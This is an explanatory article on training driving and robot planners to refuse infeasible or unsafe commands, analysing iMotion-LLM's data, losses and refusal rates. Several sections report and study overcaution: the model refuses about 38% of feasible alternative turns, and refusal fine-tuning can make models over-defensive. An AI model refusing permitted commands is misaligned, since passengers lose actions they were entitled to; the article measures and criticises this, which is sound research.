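# Training instruction-following planners on infeasible commands so that they learn to refuse them

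## Why a planner trained only on achievable commands does not learn to refuse

An instruction-following planner is a model that takes a command in ordinary language and a view of its surroundings, and produces a course of action. For a car, the output is a trajectory, a series of positions for the next few seconds. For a robot arm it is a stream of motor actions, and for an agent that operates a phone it is a series of taps. Engineers mostly build these planners by imitation. They record a person or a scripted expert carrying out tasks, label each recording with a command that describes it, and train the model to reproduce the recording when given the command.

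A passenger might say "turn left" at a junction with no road on the left. *Conditional Driving from Natural Language Instructions* (Roh, Paxton and colleagues, 2019) gives this as an example of what non-experts will ask of a self-driving car. A planner can't easily learn to handle this by imitation, because no recorded driver turned left where there was no left turn. The training data may include thousands of left turns and thousands of junctions without one, but no example of the command "turn left" at such a junction.

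### What imitation training leaves open

Write *s* for the scene, *c* for the command and *a* for the action that the driver or demonstrator took. A data set holds *N* such triples, and training adjusts the planner's parameters θ to maximise the total log-probability of the recorded actions:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i,c_i)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s,c)$ is the probability the planner assigns to action *a* given the scene and the command. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives the negative of this objective as a loss to minimise for vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which map camera images and a command directly to robot actions.

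Every term in the sum comes from a recorded triple. The junction without a left turn, paired with "turn left", contributes no term, so changing the planner's response to that pair doesn't change the total. The response depends on how the network extends what it learned from similar cases, and the planner may or may not carry out the command. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cartender*, measured how often this happens with a driving planner whose trajectory generator had learned only from feasible commands. With the component that screens commands switched off, the planner carried out 53.36% of infeasible commands, meaning commands that the car could not properly carry out in the scene.

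The planner also has no output for refusing. Its probabilities must add up to one over the available actions, all of which are motions. Adding a "refuse" output would not help by itself. Every recorded target is a motion, so any probability the planner gave to refusing would reduce the probability of the recorded motion and lower the total that training maximizes. Training on the old data would therefore push the probability of refusing towards zero on every recorded pair.

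Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, describe the same gap in robot arms. Each demonstration begins with a task and ends when the task is complete, and some data pipelines also delete the steps in which the arm stands still. The data therefore contain no examples of holding still on request, and all six policies they tested began to move even on an empty command. In indoor navigation, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *VLN-NF* that the usual benchmarks assume the object named in the command exists, and that standard agents have no output for "not found".

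There is a further difficulty, which concerns whether the planner uses the command at all. As Chen and colleagues argue, a policy that ignores the command and a policy that obeys it regardless of the scene can fit the recordings equally well. In many data sets the scene nearly gives the command away: if the camera shows a drawer, the command probably concerns opening or closing it. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* expresses this as a bound on conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the command once the image is known: $H(c\mid s)\le\varepsilon$, with ε small. The cost of ignoring the command follows from standard information theory. The best achievable loss rises by

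$$H(a\mid s)-H(a\mid s,c)=I(a;c\mid s)\le H(c\mid s)\le\varepsilon$$

where *I* is the information that the command carries about the action beyond what the image already supplies. When ε is small, training has little reason to prefer a planner that reads its commands.

*LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot policy trained and run without any commands succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, averaged over 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version that received commands. The training and test scenes were very similar, so the gap may be wider elsewhere. Still, a planner that can succeed using the image alone does not have to learn to detect when the command conflicts with the image.

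A planner can look sensible while ignoring an infeasible command. The driving planner in *MOJITO* (2026), given a left or right turn command on a straight lane, makes no unreasonable sharp turn. That is better than leaving the road, but the passenger gets no sign that the car has ignored the command, and a planner that gave commands little weight would behave the same way. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of refusal in language models, reserve "abstention" for declining to answer and count ignoring or reframing a question as a failure to follow instructions.

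### Reasons to refuse, and reasons to ask

Some commands are impossible in the scene, such as the command to turn left where there is no left turn. Another example is a command with a false premise, which assumes something untrue of the scene. *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made such commands for a robot arm by changing "go push the blue block" to "go push the orange block" where there was no orange block. To refuse correctly, the planner has to compare the command with what the camera shows.

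Other commands are infeasible because the robot arm's joints do not permit the motion, even though the object is present and the words make sense. A different robot at the same table might be able to carry out the same command, so an image of the table is not enough to determine feasibility. The planner also needs information about the robot's body.

A command can be unsafe even though the vehicle is able to carry it out. For example, a car can accelerate towards a crossing with a pedestrian on it. A planner that checks only whether the road and the engine allow the manoeuvre will accept this command. To refuse it, the planner must also predict what would follow and have a standard for how much risk is acceptable.

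Song and colleagues sort defective commands more finely, into six kinds. Three are false premises about an object's surface appearance, its shape or size, and its identity. The other three are impossible motions, unsafe commands, and irrelevant or nonsensical commands. Wen and colleagues make a comparable division for language models, which may refuse because of the query, the model's own limits, or human values. Success on one kind is weak evidence of success on another, since a planner can learn to check for orange blocks without learning anything about pedestrians.

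Ambiguous commands are a separate case from infeasible ones. If there are two left turns close together, the car can carry out "take the left up there" once it knows which turn the passenger means, so the useful response is to ask.

The MoTIF data set gives some evidence that people treat the cases differently. In *A Dataset for Interactive Vision-Language Navigation with Unknown Command Feasibility*, Burns, Arsan and colleagues (2022) collected more than 6,100 commands for 125 Android apps. One group of workers wrote the commands. A second group tried them on real phones, reported whether each could be done, and could ask a follow-up question if it could not. To make feasibility less certain, Burns and colleagues also paired commands with similar apps that they had not been written for. One such command was to open Spotify's settings and clear the search history, but the settings had no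 such option.

Workers judged 29.2% of the tasks infeasible. Of these, 16.8% came from app-specific pairings rather than mismatched apps, so even people who know a system ask it for things it cannot do. For instance, a request written for the NASA app failed because the app's interactive features had changed.

The workers also recorded why an attempt failed. They marked 911 attempts as impossible, 159 as unclear (the task seemed possible, but the worker could not find out how to do it) and 300 as premature (something else had to happen first). They wrote 136 follow-up questions for the 159 unclear attempts but only 253 for the 911 impossible ones. A third of the attempts grouped as "infeasible" were unclear or premature, so a planner trained to refuse all of them would turn down many commands that it could have carried out once one question was answered.

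### Two error rates and the precision of refusals

Two rates measure the errors of a planner that can refuse. The false refusal rate is the share of feasible and safe commands that it refuses. The missed refusal rate is the share of commands calling for refusal that it accepts. Research on language models uses equivalent measures. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an abstention rate on queries that call for refusal, equal to one minus the missed refusal rate, and an over-abstention rate on answerable queries, equal to the false refusal rate.

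Neither the false refusal rate nor the missed refusal rate means much alone. A planner can get a perfect zero on the first by accepting every command, or on the second by refusing every command, without using any information about the scene. A plain count of refusals is no better, because it combines appropriate refusals with false ones, as *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) notes of abstention in general.

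The precision of refusals is the share of refusals that were correct. It matters to users because they need to know whether to believe a refusal. Burns and colleagues published enough detail about their best feasibility classifier to work out all three figures. Of the cases in its test set, 76.4% were feasible tasks that it accepted, 11.0% were infeasible tasks that it rejected, 4.0% were feasible tasks that it rejected, and 8.6% were infeasible tasks that it accepted.

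| System, on the MoTIF test set | False refusal | Missed refusal | Precision of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | undefined, as it never refuses |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 19.6% |
| Classifier of Burns and colleagues | 5.0% | 43.9% | 73.3% |

Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this. The classifier is right in 87.4% of cases, but accepting every command would be right in 80.4%. Unlike a planner in use, the classifier was also given the screens that a human had visited while attempting the task, so the hard work of looking for the missing function was already done. Burns and colleagues therefore regard the result as an initial upper bound.

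Precision depends on how often infeasible commands turn up. If *p* is their share of all commands, *F* the false refusal rate and *M* the missed refusal rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p(1-M)}{p(1-M)+(1-p)F}$$

If the classifier's two error rates stay the same, its precision still changes with *p*. Precision rises to about 92% on a test set that is half infeasible. It falls to about 10% in a service where one command in a hundred is infeasible, which means that about nine refusals in ten are mistakes. Test sets for refusal usually contain a far higher share of infeasible commands than passengers would give, so a classifier with high precision on such a test may be much less precise in a car.

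False refusals need particular attention because training a planner to refuse can cause them. Wen and colleagues report that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, improves abstention when the examples include refusals. Some of the studies in their survey also found that it made models more conservative and increased incorrect refusals.

### An early attempt with misleading directions

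In 2019, Roh and colleagues tried the remedy on a two-level driving model in a simulator. A high-level policy chose a sub-task (turn left, turn right, go straight through the junction, or follow the lane), and low-level policies controlled steering and throttle.

Roh and colleagues took their language data from a game in which one player drove and the other read the map and gave directions. Of the 4,889 expressions they counted, 913 asked for something outside the actions defined in the environment. The game transcripts include players asking the driver to reverse or to park. The researchers removed the 913 expressions, along with 379 that held no meaningful command. This was ordinary data cleaning, but it removed about 26% of the expressions, including the requests from which a model might have learned what it could not do.

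A separate experiment included some commands generated to be impossible on the map, such as "go straight" at a T-junction. The model was trained to stop when told to go straight where no road continued, and to go straight when told to make an impossible turn. In a simulated town that the model had not seen in training, the full version behaved as intended in 94.6% of episodes. A version whose high-level policy also saw the camera image but kept no record of earlier sub-tasks did so in 96.8%, and a version whose high-level policy received only the words did so in 74.2%. The words-only version failed only on commands that covered two junctions, and every version was perfect on single commands.

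The comparison supports the view that the part of the model that interprets the command needs to see the road. It does not show that the added commands caused the good behaviour, because Roh and colleagues reported no version trained without them. They also tested this model only on misleading commands, so its false refusal rate is unknown. It may have begun to stop at junctions where "go straight" was a valid command. And when a car drives straight on after being told to turn left, its passenger cannot tell whether it misheard.

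### Three design choices

Later experiments differ in where the infeasible commands come from. People can write them, as in MoTIF, which is realistic but expensive. A program can swap one word in a feasible command, as Song and colleagues did with the coloured blocks, or a language model can rewrite the whole sentence. Both automatic methods produce thousands of examples with little effort, but somebody has to check that the new commands really are infeasible. Automatic rewriting may also leave a pattern in the wording, which a planner could learn to recognise without looking at the scene.

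The experiments also differ in what the model learns to output. Roh and colleagues used a substitute manoeuvre as the output. Jang and colleagues trained a robot arm to hold still, Song and colleagues trained their model to produce a special rejection marker, and Su and colleagues added "not found" to a navigation agent's choices. An explicit output, such as the marker or "not found", is easier to count and to pass on to the user, but it does not stop the machine unless the component that controls the motion acts on it.

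The remaining choice is how much of the training data the added commands should make up. Jang and colleagues replaced the command in 15% of samples. Felemban, Hroub and colleagues (2024) used 30% infeasible driving directions in *iMotion-LLM*, and half of the commands in Su and colleagues' data set are infeasible. Work on language models suggests that this share matters. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues in which a small number of safety examples reduced harmful answers without weakening general ability, but an excessive number made the models overly defensive.

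## iMotion-LLM: driving directions labelled possible or impossible

iMotion-LLM is a driving model that takes a command such as "turn left" and produces two things: a short text that accepts or rejects the command, and six candidate trajectories for the next eight seconds. Felemban and colleagues presented it at the computer vision conference WACV in March 2026, after releasing a first version in June 2024. They trained it on recorded commands, which match what the driver actually did, and on infeasible commands labelled for rejection. They left out feasible alternatives, meaning commands that the car could have carried out but the driver did not. The finished model rejects about 93% of infeasible commands, but it also refuses about 38% of feasible alternatives.

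### How the script labels a direction

The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of real traffic. Each one contains a map of the lanes and the movements of up to 33 road users. The model is given 1.1 seconds of motion and predicts the next eight seconds. Felemban and colleagues wrote a script that adds commands to these recordings, and they call the resulting data set InstructWaymo. It covers about 400,000 scenarios. Any vehicle in a scenario can receive the command, so the data set yields about 1.3 million training examples.

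The script first sorts the recorded motion into one of five directions: stay stationary, go straight, turn right, turn left, or make a left U-turn. A vehicle counts as stationary if its speed never exceeds 2 metres per second and it travels no more than 5 metres. It counts as going straight if its heading changes by no more than 30 degrees. A larger change counts as a turn, or as a U-turn if the vehicle also ends up more than 5 metres in the opposite direction. The vehicle goes straight in about 67% of the training examples, turns left in 17% and turns right in 14%. It is stationary in only 1.3% and makes a U-turn in 0.35%.

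The direction the driver took becomes the recorded command, and the script treats it as feasible without checking. To judge the other four, the script searches for lanes that the car could reach from its current position and heading. It limits the search to the distance the car could travel in eight seconds if it gained at most 15 km/h and kept to the speed limit, up to a maximum of 60 metres. If a lane within that range leads in a given direction, that direction is a feasible alternative. Staying stationary is feasible if the car is doing no more than 65 km/h, because it can then stop within eight seconds. The script labels every remaining direction infeasible.

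If a car travelling at 18 km/h speeds up steadily to 33 km/h, it covers about 57 metres in eight seconds, so the script checks lanes up to 57 metres away. A car at 50 km/h would cover more than 110 metres, but the script caps the distance at 60 metres. A left turn 80 metres ahead then counts as infeasible, although the car would reach it in less than six seconds. "Infeasible" in this data set means that no mapped lane leads that way within a short distance. The rules ignore traffic lights, pedestrians and other cars, so a "feasible" turn may still be illegal or dangerous.

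The researchers checked samples of the labels and found that 98% of the recorded directions and 91% of the feasible and infeasible labels were correct. Raising the limit on how far ahead to look reduced the accuracy of the feasibility labels to 84% at 100 metres and 79% at 500. Changing the speed and stopping rules left it between 89% and 92%. Each setting was checked on only 20 samples per category, so a difference of two or three points means little. The researchers checked every test example by hand and filtered out the errors, but the training set still contains labelling errors.

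### The model and its training mix

Felemban and colleagues built on GameFormer, a network that predicts how traffic will move. Its encoder converts the lanes and the past motion of nearby vehicles into lists of numbers, or vectors, and its decoder converts these into trajectories. GameFormer takes no command, so the researchers made a version called C-GameFormer, which adds a learned vector for the commanded direction to the decoder's input. They trained C-GameFormer only on recorded commands.

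iMotion-LLM starts from a trained C-GameFormer and adds a language model, LLaMA-7B, between the encoder and the decoder. The language model receives the command in words together with the scene vectors, which a small added layer converts into a form it can process. It then writes its answer and produces two new vectors. One represents the command and takes the place of C-GameFormer's direction vector. The other is an updated description of the car. The decoder uses both to generate the six trajectories.

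In the training mix, 70% of the examples are recorded commands with the trajectory that the driver followed. The other 30% are infeasible commands, which come with a text rejecting the command but no trajectory. The loss that training minimises for each example is

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + m\,L_{\text{trajectory}}$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ measures how poorly the language model predicted the target text, and $L_{\text{trajectory}}$ measures how poorly the decoder predicted the recorded path. The switch *m* is 1 for a recorded command and 0 for an infeasible one. The text loss thus applies to every example, while the trajectory loss applies only where a trajectory exists.

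Because of this masking, Felemban and colleagues, unlike Roh and colleagues, did not have to invent a substitute manoeuvre for each impossible direction. However, it also means that the decoder is not trained on what the car should do after a refusal.

Fine-tuning used only a quarter of the data set, or about 323,000 examples, of which roughly 97,000 would be infeasible commands at the 30% share. Longer training brought no further improvement. The researchers also sampled the recorded commands evenly across the five directions, because most cars in the raw data go straight. This raised the share of trajectories that followed feasible alternative commands from about 20% to 52%.

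The answers follow a template. In the 2024 version of the model, an acceptance described the planned motion and ended with an "accepted" marker, while a rejection stated that "there are no lanes that allow this direction" and ended with a "rejected" marker. The model gave the same reason for rejecting a command to stay stationary, which the script had labelled infeasible because of the car's speed. The stated reason is therefore poor evidence of what the network detected, and it would have misled a passenger.

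In the same example, the model rejected the command to stay stationary but generated a trajectory in which the car stopped. The masked loss doesn't train the model to make its text and motion agree after a refusal, so a car would have to check the text before using a trajectory.

Writing an answer also slows the model down. On a data-centre graphics processor, it takes 0.25 seconds to produce trajectories alone and 2.1 seconds to produce them with a written answer. A car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres in 2.1 seconds, about half the distance within which the script searches for lanes. Felemban and colleagues consider such models better suited for now to offline work, such as generating traffic for simulators.

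### What the model accepts and refuses

The test set gives equal weight to recorded commands, feasible alternatives and infeasible commands. The published percentages are consistent with 1,500 commands of each kind, with 300 per direction.

| Kind of command | Label in training | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | accept | 97.33% | 2.67% |
| Feasible alternative | none | 62.27% | 37.73% |
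| Infeasible | reject | 7.27% | 92.73% |

Felemban and colleagues summarise these results as 84% average accuracy in detecting feasibility, which is the plain average of 97.33%, 62.27% and 92.73%. A model that accepted every command would score 67% on the same measure, because two thirds of the test commands are feasible. The average also combines two very different false refusal rates for feasible commands: under 3% for recorded commands and nearly 38% for alternatives.

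The labelling script distinguished feasible alternatives from infeasible commands with about 91% accuracy, whereas the trained model averages 77.5% on those two groups. The comparison is rough because the 91% comes from a small sample. The script uses only the lane map and the car's position, heading, speed and speed limit, all of which a car with a map would have while driving. For five fixed directions, running the script in the car might well work better than training a network to imitate it. Training is more useful for commands that no short list of rules covers, such as the freely worded unsafe commands on which Felemban and colleagues also trained the model.

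A model can accept a command and then fail to carry it out, so the researchers also measured what the trajectories did. Their instruction-following recall is the share of generated trajectories that end in the commanded direction. For *N* commands with *M* trajectories each,

$$\text{IFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[D^{\text{generated}}_{i,j}=D^{\text{commanded}}_{i}\right]$$

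The term in the sum is 1 if trajectory *j* goes in the direction of command *i*, and 0 otherwise. If two of the six trajectories go straight, the command "go straight" scores one third. The researchers calculate the recall for each direction and average the five results, so U-turns count as much as going straight.

The paper compares iMotion-LLM with GameFormer and MTR, two traffic predictors that receive no command. It also compares iMotion-LLM with C-GameFormer and C-MTR, versions of those predictors that take a direction and learned only from recorded commands.

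| Model | Recall, recorded commands | Recall, feasible alternatives | Can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameFormer | 66.89% | 15.21% | no |
| MTR | 53.46% | 16.64% | no |
| C-GameFormer | 83.10% | 48.70% | no |
| C-MTR | 64.29% | 52.22% | no |
| iMotion-LLM | 87.30% | 52.24% | yes |

iMotion-LLM follows both kinds of feasible command about four points better than C-GameFormer, from which it was built. The accuracy of its paths hardly changed. The best of its trajectories lay on average 0.67 metres from the recorded path, against 0.65 for C-GameFormer. Adding the language model and the infeasible commands together did not, on these measures, make the car drive worse. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the infeasible commands from that of the language model or the extra training.

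The 2024 version shows the drawback of refusing more clearly, because Felemban and colleagues reported recall both with and without the refusals. When they counted every refused command as one that the car did not follow, iMotion-LLM's recall on infeasible commands was 6.6%, compared with 16.8% for C-GameFormer. Its recall on feasible alternatives, which are possible directions other than the recorded one, was 21.7%, compared with 43.1%. iMotion-LLM therefore followed infeasible commands about ten percentage points less often, but it also followed feasible alternatives about 21 points less often.

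When refusals were ignored, 20.4% of iMotion-LLM's trajectories followed the infeasible direction, slightly more than C-GameFormer's 16.8%. Training on rejection texts had not made the motion itself more cautious. The drop in this rate to 6.6% came entirely from discarding the trajectories of commands that the text rejected.

### Why the model refuses possible turns

In 2024 the model accepted only 41.2% of feasible alternatives, against 95.1% of recorded commands. Felemban and colleagues offered two reasons for the gap. Driving in an unrecorded direction may differ from anything in the real data, which makes it harder for the model to generalise. A direction that the script labels feasible may also be unsafe, unlawful or inconvenient. They show a scene in which the model rejected "turn right" although the script had labelled the turn feasible. Hand-checking the 2026 test set should have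 removed wrong lane labels, but a careful driver might still avoid a turn that passed the check.

The make-up of the training data suggests another explanation, though no published experiment tests it. Every manoeuvre labelled "accept" is one the driver made, and every manoeuvre labelled "reject" is one the script classified as impossible. No example labels a feasible alternative "accept", so the training data fit two different rules almost equally well.

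| Kind of command | Training label | "Accept what is possible" | "Accept what the driver would have done anyway" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | accept | accept | usually accept |
| Infeasible | reject | reject | reject |
| Feasible alternative | none | accept | reject |

The command to stay stationary illustrates the problem. In recorded examples, the car is barely moving, because the script requires its speed to stay within 2 metres per second, or about 7 km/h. In infeasible examples, the car is travelling faster than 65 km/h. A network could separate the two groups perfectly by accepting the command below 65 km/h, below 40 km/h, or only when the car is almost at rest. Most feasible alternatives lie between the two groups, and the training labels don't indicate how to treat them.

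(The same definitions make the command hard to obey. A car that brakes from 40 km/h to a halt has exceeded 2 metres per second on the way, so, taken literally, the scoring rule would not count its trajectory as stationary. This may be part of the reason why recall on this alternative was only 17%, compared with 68–70% for going straight and for ordinary turns.)

For turns, the same problem arises when the network is unsure of the road layout. Let *z* stand for what the network can make out of a scene, so that several different scenes may share the same *z*. Let *p* be the share of drivers in those scenes who took direction *c*, and let *q* be the probability that the training set uses *c* as the infeasible command there. Leaving aside the balancing of directions, the acceptance probability that best fits a 70/30 mix is

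$$P(\text{accept}\mid z,c)=\frac{0.7\,p}{0.7\,p+0.3\,q}$$

For a left turn with *q* = 0.05, the formula gives a 96% probability of acceptance if half the drivers turned left in such scenes, and 48% if only 2% did. The network is equally uncertain about the road in both cases, but this leads to a refusal only when the turn is unusual. If the network could read the lanes perfectly, *q* would be zero for every possible turn, and drivers' habits would no longer affect the decision.

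The model seems to assess the road as well as it can and to rely on what drivers usually do when it is uncertain. It accepts 62% of alternatives, far more than it would if it strictly followed the "what the driver would have done" rule. It also accepts 97% of recorded commands, which must include some surprising ones.

Errors in the training labels may add to the effect. If the script labels a possible turn infeasible, that example trains the model to reject a feasible alternative. The training data contains no other feasible alternatives. If 9% of the infeasible labels were wrong, the data would include nearly 9,000 such examples.

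The explanation only works if the network can predict what the driver was likely to do, and GameFormer's results show that it can. Without a command, GameFormer sends 66.89% of its trajectories in the recorded direction and only 15.21% in a given feasible alternative. A model that always went straight would score 20% on recorded commands, because the measure averages over five directions. The lanes and the first 1.1 seconds of motion evidently reveal much of what comes next, as when a car is already slowing for a turn.

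Other driving models also tend to prefer one manoeuvre. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated cars twice from the same starting conditions, with two feasible commands that could not both be followed, such as turning left and going straight. For 93.2% of the successful runs, the matching run with the other command failed. Most of these models would carry out one manoeuvre whichever command they received, or fail when asked for the other. The experiment measured how the cars moved, not whether the models accepted or rejected commands, so it supports the explanation only indirectly. Felemban and colleagues caution that their strong results on recorded commands may partly reflect biases in the driving logs rather than genuine control.

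The paper's tests of ten versions of iMotion-LLM offer more direct evidence. The versions differ in the language model, in the layers that connect it to the rest of the system, or in which parts were fine-tuned. In nine of the ten, acceptance of feasible alternatives lies between 62.27% and 66.07%, while recall on those alternatives ranges from 16.49% to 52.24%. Some designs therefore produced the alternative manoeuvre about three times as often as others, but accepted the command at about the same rate.

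The figure barely changes across designs, so it probably depends on something they share. None of them was trained on feasible alternatives labelled "accept", which fits the explanation above. They also share a test set, and if about a third of its feasible alternatives were turns that no sensible driver would make, every version might refuse them for good reason.

The tenth version, which used the language model Vicuna-7B, accepted 94.47% of recorded commands, close to the others, but reportedly accepted only 39.80% of feasible alternatives and rejected only 6.13% of infeasible commands. A model with those rates would accept infeasible commands more often than feasible alternatives, which neither rule in the table would produce. Subtracting the last two figures from 100 gives 60.20% and 93.87%, both near the results of the other versions, so the table may have swapped acceptances and rejections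 for these two figures. Felemban and colleagues do not explain the result, and it can't count as evidence for or against any account of the gap.

A breakdown of refusals by direction would show whether the model mainly refuses rare manoeuvres. Two fifths of the alternatives in the test appear to be commands to stay stationary or make a U-turn, which account for under 2% of the recordings. If the model refused nearly all of these and accepted nearly everything else, it would refuse about 40% of the alternatives, close to the 37.73% observed. The 2024 test contained an even larger share of rare manoeuvres. U-turns made up 47% of its feasible alternatives but only 1.5% of the training recordings. Acceptance was lower in that test, as one would expect if the model tends to refuse rare manoeuvres. However, the researchers changed the training data, the list of directions and the test between versions,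 so the improvement could have other causes.

A better experiment would add feasible alternatives to the training data with an "accept" text and no trajectory. The masked loss already allows this, and InstructWaymo already contains the labels. If the model accepted more of the alternatives and still rejected infeasible commands as often, the missing labels would be the likely cause of the gap. If it still refused a third of the feasible alternatives, the cause would more likely be the test set or how the network represents the road. Training the model to drive the alternatives is harder because nobody recorded trajectories for them. Chen and colleagues construct such trajectories for manoeuvres the driver did not take.

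### One thousand commands

The practical effect of the refusal rates depends on what passengers ask for. Suppose a car receives 1,000 commands, of which 50 are infeasible, 475 match the manoeuvre expected from the scene, and 475 are feasible alternatives. If the test rates carry over to the road, the model produces the following refusals.

| Kind of command | Number given | Refused |
|---|---|---|
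| Matches the expected manoeuvre | 475 | 13 |
| Feasible alternative | 475 | 179 |
| Infeasible | 50 | 46 |
| Total | 1,000 | 238 |

Only about 46 of the model's roughly 238 refusals are correct, a precision of 19%. The rest reject feasible commands. The model also accepts about four of the 50 infeasible commands.

Most of the wrong refusals are of feasible alternatives. If the model refused these as rarely as it refuses recorded commands, it would make about 72 refusals, roughly two thirds of them correct. A larger share of refusals would also be correct if passengers seldom asked for anything unexpected. With 855 commands that match the expected manoeuvre and 95 feasible alternatives, the model would make about 105 refusals, 44% of them correct.

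An even split may be closer to real use than it first appears, because a passenger has little reason to tell a car to go straight when it is already about to. Commands matter most when the passenger wants the car to do something other than its default, and iMotion-LLM mistakenly refuses those commands most often. No one has published a count of what passengers ask such a system to do, so the shares in the example are assumptions.

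### The missing control

Felemban and colleagues do not report training iMotion-LLM both with and without the infeasible commands while keeping everything else the same, which would show what those commands contributed. C-GameFormer and C-MTR were trained only on recorded commands, but they have no language model and cannot output a refusal, so they can serve as a comparison only for the trajectories, not for the decisions.

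Even without the experiment, the rejection texts almost certainly taught the model to refuse, because a version trained only on recorded commands would have had no examples of rejection. How many of these texts it needed is much less certain. The researchers report results for only one mix, 70% to 30%, so the results don't show whether a smaller share of infeasible commands would have produced fewer false refusals, or whether a larger share would have caught the remaining 7% of infeasible commands.

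The lack of a control leaves more doubt about the motion, because a model that has never seen an infeasible command may still not carry one out. *RetroMotion* (2025) describes a traffic predictor trained only on recorded motion. The predictor first forecasts each road user's path separately, then revises the paths together. The researchers gave it a "turn left" command by replacing the last four seconds of the initial paths with a quarter circle, ignoring the road. In one example, where a car could not turn left, the revision reversed the command. Across the test set, the estimated probability of staying on the road rose from 0.64 for the raw left-turn instructions to 0.85 after revision.

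C-GameFormer behaved similarly in the 2024 tests. It had never trained on infeasible commands, but when it was given them, only 16.8% of its trajectories followed the command. Most of the protection against driving in an impossible direction therefore predated the rejection text. The text added a way to tell the passenger that the command was rejected, and a basis for discarding the trajectories that would still have followed it.

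Other groups could run the missing comparison. Felemban and colleagues have published their code, although according to their project page, reproducing the paper's results in full still requires trained models and test-set files. A new pair of training runs would need the Waymo recordings, the labelling script and a fresh test set, but not the original trained model. Researchers could also add a third run with the feasible alternatives labelled "accept".

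## Unsafe driving commands: refusing what is possible but dangerous

Felemban and colleagues also trained iMotion-LLM to refuse commands that the car could carry out but should not. They built a second data set for this, Open-Vocabulary InstructNuPlan. Its commands are free-form sentences, such as "accelerate to 20 km/h as you approach the crosswalk", instead of five fixed directions. The model judged about 96% of the test commands correctly and refused at most 3.4% of the safe ones.

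### Where the commands come from

The recordings come from NuPlan, a public collection of driving logs sorted by situation. The researchers chose 14 situations, including waiting for a pedestrian to cross, following a slow car, driving behind a bicycle and crossing an intersection. They sampled equally from each to get 7,119 training scenes and 124 test scenes, or about nine test scenes per situation.

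For each situation, they listed up to ten safe and ten unsafe behaviours, based on traffic rules and good practice for self-driving cars. They then sorted the recorded driver's motion into one of eight patterns, such as slowing down, maintaining speed or not moving, and looked up which behaviours were listed as safe or unsafe in that case. For example, if the car had stopped for a pedestrian, staying still was safe and any movement was unsafe.

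GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, turned these entries into commands, each with a sentence explaining why it was safe or unsafe. Some commands mention the scene, as in "slow down before the intersection due to oncoming traffic", while others don't, as in "reduce speed to 30 km/h". This produced 115,097 training pairs and 2,078 test pairs, or 16 to 17 for each scene.

A command in this data set is therefore labeled unsafe if it breaks a rule written for that kind of situation, without any calculation of whether the car would hit something. Overly cautious commands can also be labeled unsafe. For example, a command to stay at 0 km/h for a long time counts as unsafe because it obstructs traffic, although a passenger who feels ill might have good reason to give it.

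Human annotators and GPT-5 each checked a random 10% of the pairs, scoring how well the command and its explanation fitted the scene. The humans gave an average of 9.0 out of 10 and GPT-5 gave 9.4, and their scores had a correlation of 0.88. Scores this high rule out widespread nonsense, but they do not give the share of wrong labels. An average of 9.0 could come from small flaws in every pair, or from perfect scores for 90% of the pairs and zero for the rest.

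### Few false refusals, on a favourable test

| Command | Mentions the scene | Judged correctly | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | no | 96.61% | 3.39% false refusals |
| Safe | yes | 98.39% | 1.61% false refusals |
| Unsafe | no | 95.00% | 5.00% missed refusals |
| Unsafe | yes | 96.88% | 3.12% missed refusals |

Felemban and colleagues describe the model as slightly better at detecting unsafe commands, but their figures show the reverse. The 2,078 test commands share only 124 scenes, so a few scenes may account for differences of a point or two.

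With directions, the model refused 38% of feasible alternatives. One difference is that the new training data include a wide variety of safe commands labelled "accept", whereas the direction data had no feasible alternatives with that label. If the missing labels caused the earlier refusals, we would expect the low false refusal rate seen here.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers derived the safe commands from what the driver did. The fairer comparison is with recorded directions, of which the model refused 2.67%, about the same as here. The test does not measure how the model treats requests that differ from what the driver did but would often be safe, such as slowing down a little where the driver held a steady speed.

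If these rates held on the road, 1,000 commands of which 50 were unsafe would produce about 72 refusals, 48 of them correct, for a precision of 67%. Precision was 19% in the earlier example for directions, which assumed that half the feasible commands asked for something the driver had not done. This example assumes that none do.

### Whether the wording gives the answer away

A model might reach 96% from the wording of the commands alone. A single language model wrote all the commands from entries already marked safe or unsafe, and the wording can reveal the label. One unsafe command tells the car to stop "unexpectedly" on a crosswalk, and another tells it to stand still "for a long time". Felemban and colleagues suggest that explicitly dangerous wording may have helped the model detect unsafe commands. They report no text-only baseline, which would receive the command without the road scene.

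How well such a baseline could do depends on how many commands change their label with the scene. Suppose that the words settle the label for most commands, and that for the remaining share *k* the same words are safe in half the scenes and unsafe in the other half. A model that reads only the words can then reach an accuracy of at most

$$1-\frac{k}{2}$$

It would match iMotion-LLM's reported average of 96.25% only if *k* were at most 7.5%. Commands like "reduce speed to 30 km/h" suggest that the true share is higher, at least among commands that don't mention the scene, but there is no published count.

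With a one-billion-parameter LLaMA as its language model, iMotion-LLM scored 96.50% on safety, so the task does not require a large model. With Vicuna-7B, it scored 96.25% despite a very low reported rejection rate for infeasible directions. If that rate is not a reporting error, the model could judge safety even though it could not judge the lanes, which would be some indirect evidence that it relied on the wording of the commands.

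In one published example, however, the model was given the command "resume moving at a normal speed" and answered that the car would be failing to wait for pedestrians, whom the command does not mention. The model may have detected the pedestrians in the scene, or it may have learned that "resume" tends to go with a pedestrian crossing.

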